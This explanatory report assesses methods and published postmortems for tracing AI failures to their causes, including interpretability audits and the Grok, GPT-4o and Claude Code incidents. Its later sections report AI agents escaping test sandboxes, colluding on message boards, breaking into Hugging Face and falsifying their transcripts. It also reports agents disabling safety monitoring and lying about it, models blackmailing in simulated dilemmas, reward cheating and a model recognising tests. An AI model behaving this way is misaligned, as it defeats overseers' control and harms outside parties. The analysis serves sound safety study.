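Anthropic has also tried translating activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Both copies were rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it, which reading transcripts alone would miss. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

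Those checks are essential because the reward doesn't require the sentences to be true, only that they let the second copy rebuild the activation. A false sentence can do that if the two copies use it as a code. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a smaller open model in which training started from implausible descriptions. The finished system rebuilt activations almost as accurately as usual, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. A high reconstruction score is therefore no evidence that a particular sentence is correct. As with the chain of thought, an investigator could use such sentences to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by patching or steering.

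### Auditing games

Nobody knows the true internal cause of a real accident, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted a cause. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing supposed flaws in the reward models that developers use to score answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that the second stage had never rewarded, which suggested a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

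Four teams that didn't know the model's objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, provocative prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

The result favours giving investigators full access, but four teams is a very small sample. Three successes in three attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 29 per cent. The game also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the same three teams had both. The training data included documents that described the flaws outright, so a good search could come close to the answer without interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their method can solve a similar problem without the training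 data, which is better evidence that access to a model's internals is useful on its own.

The game used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model without one. Accident investigators need that figure too, since the language model judges in Du and Chen's tests blamed somebody in every accident that had no culprit.

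Another reason to discount success on planted causes is that narrow training can leave easily readable traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models narrowly trained to have unusual properties, such as false beliefs about baking or a love of cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the training and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference still pointed to the subject of the training. When they added it back into the model with false beliefs about baking, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

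An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only converse with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace came from overfitting, because every training example shared the same theme. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of it. Developers train their actual models on much more varied data, so the tendency that led to the refund would probably have left a much fainter trace.

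The same warning applies to the persona results, which also come from narrow training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was relatively easy because they knew the behaviour in advance, could reproduce it readily, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An accident investigator may have none of these advantages.

### From a behaviour back to training text

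Internal evidence can show that a model contains a villainous character but not where it learned one. Influence functions are the main mathematical tool for that question. They estimate how some quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of the agent's $480 refund request, would change if one training example $z$ had counted slightly more:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

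The last term, $\nabla L(z)$, is the direction in which moving the weights makes them fit the example worse. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and its inverse converts $\nabla L(z)$ into a change in the weights. The first term, $\nabla f$, converts that change into a change in the output. With $N$ training examples, removing $z$ should change $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}(z)/N$.

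For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts return periods by averaging the periods given in 100 policies. The average is 40 days, and one policy gives 90. The formula estimates that removing the 90-day policy would lower the prediction by 50/100, or 0.5 days. The true change is 50/99, or about 0.505 days.

The approximation is much rougher in a large network. $H$ would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to simplify it, and training never settles exactly at the minimum that the formula assumes. The result is closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model than to that of training a new one without the example. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a simplified version of the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. When the largest model wrote that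 it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential passages included science fiction about a computer facing shutdown. The researchers didn't retrain the model without those passages to check their influence.

Redundancy is a problem here too. If the model learned the same thing from a thousand similar stories, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each could receive a negligible score even though together they explain the behaviour. As with the ten outdated returns pages, the remedy is to estimate the effect of the whole group.

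Searching for matching text is quicker. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model learned from. It favours long and unusual matches and returns the documents within seconds. If the refund agent had copied a sentence from a consumer forum, the search would find the forum. OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A model can also learn a habit from texts that share no wording with its answers.

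A developer can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Running the same test on each one shows when a behaviour appeared, which narrows the search to the data and rewards in use at the time. OpenAI reviewed its training runs in a similar way after the July 2026 incident. Comparing finished models gives much weaker evidence, because releases differ in too many ways at once. When an interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* asked why a habit had become stronger in a new Claude model, an Anthropic researcher replied that differences between releases were far from controlled experiments.

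The strongest test is to train the model again without the suspected data. If the rate of wrongful refunds then fell, Tian and Pearl's bound would give the minimum share of those refunds that would not have happened without the data. But training involves chance, so a fair comparison takes several runs with the data and several without it. At three runs per condition, testing one suspected source takes six complete training runs, and testing two sources and their interaction takes twelve. For a frontier model, even one extra training run would cost far more than almost any accident investigation could justify.

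To study the persona features with fewer resources, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. These documents featured villains, domination and manipulation, along with a good deal of sarcasm. Training the models further on cleaned-up versions of these human-written documents never produced misalignment without also making many of the answers incoherent. They also had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers based on random documents.

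So the content and form of the documents both mattered, and it may also have mattered that a model wrote them. None of this shows that villains in web text created the features. The developers of the four models haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a public substitute. Further training a finished model on such text is also different from including it earlier in training. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford.

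### Goblins

Developers can search their own records for the source of a model's behaviour, and two of them published accounts of doing so in 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent, and later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more often.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. That alone doesn't implicate training, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose it may well talk about fantasy games more.

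OpenAI then examined the reward that had trained the personality. It compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and the reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This comparison is the best part of the investigation. It is well established that the reward favoured goblins, because OpenAI could test the reward directly and holding the task constant removes the most obvious alternative explanations.

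It is less certain how the goblins spread to other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also found many creature words in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and it thinks earlier models' answers had carried the habit forward. This fits the explanation well, but some other change in training could have raised both rates together. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, though GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. This second claim is only probable, because OpenAI does not describe a pair of training runs that differed only in the reward.

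### The origin of blackmail

Anthropic's explanation of blackmail goes further beyond what was tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in simulated dilemmas. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas required the model to use tools.

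Several results support the idea of a gap. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had become tied to the name. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding unused tools to the safety exercises also helped.

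The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues reject them partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. But in that experiment they used a smaller model and only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so they could not have detected a fault in the rewards for coding or other skills.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the most widely reported claim, Anthropic's belief that the original source of the blackmail was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Their experiments added stories that portray AI as good but never removed the ones that portray it as bad. The added stories might reduce blackmail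 wherever the tendency came from, so their effect does not identify the cause.

The claim is still plausible. Vetter and colleagues cite work by others in which filtering pretraining data improved a model's later alignment, and Grosse and colleagues' result about shutdown also supports the claim. But nobody has trained Claude without the stories, so an investigator could report the missing safety training as a probable contributing factor and the science fiction only as a hypothesis. Silicon Canals, a news site, took a similar view in October 2026 when it corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause.

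### What a second examiner could confirm

A court or an accident board would want another examiner to be able to repeat the work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims over AI agents. This would give outsiders a financial reason to check the reports. What outsiders would need to check a report depends on the method used.

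| Method | What a second examiner needs | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Weights and the exact input | The probability of this act |
| Feature steering | Weights and the same dictionary of features | What the model tends to do |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data and the same simplifications | The probability of this act |
| Search for matching text | Training data | Where similar text exists |
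| Checkpoint comparison | Saved copies of the model and the test | When a tendency appeared |
| Retraining without the data | Training data, code and a very large budget | Why the model has a tendency |

Outsiders usually have none of these things for commercial models. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its goblin investigation. The company had little reason to be evasive in that case, but it would have more reason after a fatal accident.

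Even the methods that examine a single act explain only its probability. Patching might show exactly how the old page raised the chance of approval from 10 to 60 per cent, but whether the agent then approved the payment would still depend on a random draw. An investigator could measure the same rise without access to the weights, by editing the page and rerunning the agent.

Internal evidence is most useful when reruns can't decide between two explanations. Suppose that just before the agent requested the refund, a feature in its activations seemed to represent the rule that a human had to approve it, although the chain of thought never mentioned the rule. The investigator could strengthen that feature and see whether the agent then passed the request to a human. If it did, that would be evidence that the feature represents the rule, and the likely fault would be that the agent gave the rule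 too little weight. If the agent paid anyway, either the feature doesn't represent what its description suggests or the agent disregards the rule even when it is prominent, and the investigator would need further tests to tell which.

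## Developers' own reports on failures, 2025 to 2026

Most public explanations of AI failures come from the companies that built the systems, because they hold the logs, the serving code and the old weights. The goblin habit that OpenAI explained was harmless, but between April 2025 and October 2026 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic also had to explain failures that hurt or offended people. Their reports are useful case studies, although each company decided what to publish about its own failures. Much of the evidence in these reports comes from the revert test, in which engineers undo a recent change and see whether the failure stops.

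### How a revert test works

Suppose complaints about the refund agent double in the week after the retailer edits its system prompt. An engineer restores the old prompt, and complaints return to their earlier level. Restoring the prompt applies the but-for test to a failure rate. Tian and Pearl's bound can then use the two rates to limit the probability that the edit caused a particular refund to fail.

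The test is convincing when the engineer can undo one change without altering anything else. Engineers can usually do this with prompts and with serving code, the software that sends each request to a server and turns the model's probabilities into text. A company keeps the earlier versions and can often restore one within minutes. It can also put the suspect version back for a while. If the failure returns, the earlier drop in complaints probably didn't happen by itself.

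Reverting a change can still mislead. If either of two faults can cause the failure by itself, as with the two outdated returns pages, undoing only one won't stop the failure. And when undoing a change does stop the failure, the change may only have exposed an older fault.

### Three bugs in the software that serves Claude

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) summarises three bugs that Anthropic found in its serving code. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third affected the step that selects the most probable tokens before sampling, and sometimes caused it to leave out the most probable one.

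The third bug came from an older fault that a workaround had hidden. Anthropic's engineers added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem and removed it in August 2025, when they rewrote the code and thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Without it, an approximate calculation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Going back to the old code stopped the failures by hiding the fault again, so anyone relying on a revert test alone would have blamed the August rewrite. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate calculation with an exact one.

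The routing bug's apparent size depends on whether one counts requests or users. The bug affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request go to the wrong server. Even at the lower rate, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30 per cent chance of this happening at least once. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running incident record, had mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests.

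These figures count requests exposed to the bug, many of which may still have received good answers. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5 per cent of answers are bad on the right servers and 10 per cent on the wrong ones. In the worst hour, 5.8 per cent of all answers would then be bad, and the bug would account for 0.8 percentage points of that, or about 14 per cent of the bad answers. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's statement that the reported problems "were due to infrastructure bugs alone". The statement is believable as a denial that the company had secretly weakened Claude to save money, but it is too strong as a claim about every complaint, since Claude also gave bad answers before the bugs.

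Anthropic's evaluations missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

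The dates of the repairs nevertheless support the diagnosis. According to FAUN.dev, Anthropic undid the misconfiguration behind the odd characters on 2 September, corrected the routing on 4 September, and undid the faulty token selection for one model the same day and for another on 12 September. A single fault in the weights would not explain the need for separate repairs to the serving code. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how often answers were bad before and after each repair.

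### A default, a bug and a sentence

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic explained another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | When it was live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude reasoned less unless the user changed the setting |
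| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote at most 25 words between tool calls |

Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting can explain complaints from before 26 March. None of them was live between 10 and 16 April, except perhaps for users who had not yet installed the corrected version. Anthropic did not publish a daily count of complaints, which would be a good test of its whole explanation. If people complained just as much while none of the changes was live, Anthropic has missed a cause.

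Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests the lower setting made it much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff. It also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. These statements can both be true because the company changed a setting and not the model's weights, though the distinction probably matters little to a programmer who received worse code.

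The second change has the best-supported explanation. When a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, so Claude went on editing files without a record of why it had started. This accounts for the forgetfulness and repetition users described. Anthropic believes it also explains why people reached their usage limits sooner, since each deletion forced the servers to process text that would otherwise have been cached. Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which hid it in most sessions.

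Anthropic then tested whether better code review would have caught the bug. It ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 with the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Accident investigators can rarely test a missing safeguard this way. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug went live, so the result supports the recommendation to improve code review more than it shows that someone was careless in March.

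To investigate the length limits, the engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran, which matters because twenty tests of a harmless sentence have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one result that looks significant at the 5 per cent level. A fluke is less likely because the drop appeared in both models. The drop's small size helps explain why weeks of earlier testing found nothing. If the score fell from 70 to 67 per cent, engineers would need about 3,800 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

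InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who blamed training as well as the system prompt, and treats the success of that user's workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. One person's improvement is weak evidence for either claim, and it can't distinguish between the two explanations because a prompt can compensate for behavior that came from training.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's account that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July changed code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that affects what reaches the model. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, the update made Grok draw on existing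 posts by X users, including extremist ones. The code was live for 16 hours before xAI removed it.

The timing makes it very likely that the update contributed to the posts. xAI also concluded, in a statement quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", but undoing the update can't establish that. The posts may have required both the instructions and a model that would follow them that far, in which case removing either would have prevented the posts. xAI could have tested its claim by giving the same instructions and user posts to several other models. If the others hadn't praised Hitler, Grok's weights would be among the causes.

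xAI's earlier statements suggested that the model was the cause. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that on the evening of the posts, xAI spoke of using feedback from X users to "update the model". The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a tendency of the model or of the whole system. Early statements are often wrong, so a change of explanation isn't suspicious by itself, but xAI did not explain how it had ruled out the model.

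xAI also removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published its new system prompt. Those were sensible precautions, but making several changes together means that Grok's better behaviour afterwards doesn't show which of them was necessary. There was another change to consider as well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thought that training and the material Grok gathers had probably contributed too.

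A week after the posts, xAI reported two more faults, both in Grok 4, in an explanation that Willison quotes. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". It also looked up what xAI or Musk had said when asked for its opinion, so that it could agree with them. xAI addressed both faults by changing the prompts. Changing a prompt can suppress a tendency that training produced, so the success of such a fix is weak evidence of where the tendency came from.

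### Undoing a training update

A developer can also restore old weights, but that undoes every change in training at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful ideas.

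In its first explanation, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy mainly to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several causes acting together. Willison, who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

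The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing each change separately could miss this. In an invented example, the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the comparison 0.25 points towards flattery. The honest answer still wins by 0.15 with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1 and training starts to reinforce it. Both changes are causes under the but-for test, although neither would have done visible harm alone.

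OpenAI rightly calls its explanation an "early assessment". Restoring the old weights supports the claim that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but not any claim about which part did. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model with every combination of them, eight in all, several times each. OpenAI also changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, before it began restoring the old model on Monday, so users who noticed an improvement that week may have been seeing the effect of either change. The rollback also doesn't show that the older version was free of the problem, and OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

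OpenAI could have used a simpler test to check the main suspected cause, the new reward. It could have collected pairs of honest and flattering answers to the same questions and measured which ones the reward preferred, much as it did a year later when investigating the goblins. The 2025 account doesn't include this measurement, which would have shown whether the reward favoured flattery, but not how much of the final behaviour it explained.

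The evidence is better for how the update got past OpenAI's checks. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the update and now calls that the wrong decision. Showing that the launch decision passes the but-for test requires no retraining, since the public would not have received this version if the company had held it back.

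These checks were also less independent than they look. OpenAI's small user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had used to train the model. A model trained to please raters will tend to do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased, so a larger trial of the same kind would have helped very little. This is Leveson's objection to the Swiss cheese model in practice, because the same preference for agreeable answers weakened both the training and one of the checks on it.

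### No change to undo

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases from its coding work in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and that the company does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026), nobody outside the company was affected.

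OpenAI did not trace these cases to a recent edit or faulty release that it could reverse. Rewording the instructions might stop the agents from interfering with monitoring, but it would not explain why they read ordinary instructions so broadly. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that an agent is too determined to finish its task. For now, that mostly describes the behaviour. It would become an explanation if it predicted something further, for example that the agents override comparable obstacles as readily as monitoring. If they interfered with monitoring much more often, over-persistence would be a poor explanation.

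OpenAI is assessing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more widely and is developing evaluations to measure this. Until it has results, leaving the cause open is more useful than naming the instructions as the cause. The instructions would have been easy to fix, and naming them would have made the problem look closed. OpenAI's admission that it could not explain its own agents is also fairly credible, because it is embarrassing and the company had little to gain from it.

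### When the developer is the investigator

A developer investigating its own failure has reasons to prefer blaming prompts or serving code over the model's weights. Prompts and code are easy to fix, and the company can usually say it has fixed them by the time it publishes its report. The weights are the product that other customers are also using, and retraining them is slow and expensive. xAI explicitly said its model was not the cause, and Anthropic twice traced its problems to the software around the model.

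The same pattern could arise without bias, because faults in prompts and code are easier to find than faults in weights. Suppose, again with invented rates, that half of all failures come from code and half from weights, and that honest engineers identify the cause of 90 per cent of the code failures and 20 per cent of the weight failures. Then 82 per cent of the failures they explain will have a cause in the code. The fact that companies often blame their software therefore doesn't show that they are dishonest, or that weights rarely cause failures. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is evidence against the simple explanation that companies are protecting themselves, since OpenAI blamed both its training and its managers' decision to launch.

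Companies also choose which failures to report. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, but the framework is voluntary, so the company can still withhold cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI introduced it after its agents had used a German wiki as a message board and outsiders had reported this first. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had regarded the episode as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented. The published cases would be a poor sample for estimating how often each component fails, even if every published explanation were accurate.

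Outsiders can correct part of this. Rentier Digital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, a personal blog post, describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. A director at the chipmaker AMD filed it on 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Records like AMD's can provide good evidence of a decline, such as an agent starting to edit files without reading them, but they can't show that a server was deleting the agent's reasoning, because customers never see the server's code.

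How much outsiders can check depends on what the company publishes. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its servers as they were in August 2025. But Anthropic published the exact sentence that set the length limits, along with the names of the affected models, so a customer with access to those models can run a few thousand programming tasks with and without the sentence in the prompt and see whether it lowers the scores.

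## Two investigations of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using agents that were supposed to work alone in closed test environments. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

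Unlike the Grok and Claude Code failures, this one had outside investigators as well as the developer's own. OpenAI published its explanation on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had commented on drafts of their report, but they had not seen OpenAI's.

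### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It adds that the company had left safeguards off and handled early warnings badly. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

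| OpenAI's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating | Observed cases, and a correlation between training time and cheating |
| Impossible tasks drove agents to the message board | Correlation |
| Training agents to work together led them to communicate without permission | OpenAI "believes" this |
| Agents adopted one another's goals | Passages in transcripts |
| Leaving production safeguards off contributed | Preliminary experiments |
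| Staff did not escalate early warnings | The company's own timeline |

The cheating had started in training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training runs to find out how common such behaviour was. It found that agents probed the systems around them increasingly often during a run that contributed to the main model in the incident, an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The increase is consistent with rewards encouraging this behaviour, but a model may also try more of everything as it becomes more capable. OpenAI writes only that the rewards "may have contributed".

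The evidence about impossible tasks is better. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

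$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

A ratio of 47 is hard to attribute to other causes, but it doesn't establish how the hard tasks had this effect. They may have made agents desperate for another route, or kept them running longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to use the board. Because OpenAI set the limits on reasoning, this comparison is close to an experiment if the company set them without regard to the task.

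According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw. That is at least 269 tasks, which is more than the number no model had ever solved. If the estimate is right, models had already passed about 70 of the impossible tasks by some other means, and some cheating on this benchmark may have gone unnoticed before July.

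OpenAI's explanation of the unauthorised communication is the least tested. The company trains models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to settings where the tool was switched off. Its own timeline suggests that the main model may instead have learned unauthorised cooperation by practising it, since the model was in training while agents were leaving one another messages, which they had done during training since May. The first explanation would require changes to how OpenAI teaches cooperation, and the second would require a better-sealed training environment. The measurements don't show which explanation is right. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

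OpenAI also accidentally ran something like a revert test. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted their first message board. Engineers closed the security flaw they knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board, which worked differently. So the agents needed neither the old messages nor that flaw to start cooperating again. The cause must have included something that the repair left in place, such as the models' training, the impossible tasks or the agents' shared use of one service.

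### The hundredfold test

In OpenAI's production setup, which customers use, a system prompt instructs the models to stay within bounds and a harness controls what they can do. The ExploitGym agents ran with lighter, more general instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the production harness and system prompt can cut this rate more than a hundredfold. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, at least 99 per cent of the compromises in the test would not have happened with the production setup.

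That is a very large effect, but OpenAI leaves out most of what a second examiner would want to know. It calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs. It describes the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as the one for Codex, its coding agent, in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

It is also unclear which model OpenAI tested. The company stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July, and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not use it. Unless OpenAI ran the test before that date or later restored access, it must have used a different model. In that case the hundredfold drop would be weak evidence about the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

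Even a reliable figure for single agents would be hard to apply to a group. If a hundredth as many agents had attacked, there would have been 7 instead of 700. That might still have been enough for a break-in, since one agent had started the main message board and one had found the first working Hugging Face passwords. But agents mostly joined because others were already there, so with only 7 the attack might never have got going. To find out, OpenAI would have to run large groups of agents under both setups in a properly sealed environment.

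OpenAI had good reason to switch off some safeguards, since a filter that blocks cyberattacks would defeat a test of how well a model can attack. That reason doesn't apply to the software that reads agents' chains of thought and alerts staff, which OpenAI was already using on many training runs but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the stored records and concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the behaviour may have been easier to detect in this test than it would have been in July.

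An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not understand the significance of the message board. The but-for test can be applied here without a model, because if OpenAI had kept the evaluations closed after the crash until it understood the agents' communication, these agents would not have broken into Hugging Face that week.

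### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. The scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's response and how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators could not follow this up.

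OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. By the end of that visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that the transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at about 30 per cent. It then supplied more transcripts using a simpler, broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators searched this larger set for the senders of 100 random messages and found a likely sender for 99.

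The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the larger set, that agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts, so the record differed from what the agents had done. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small, obvious trial meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to notice.

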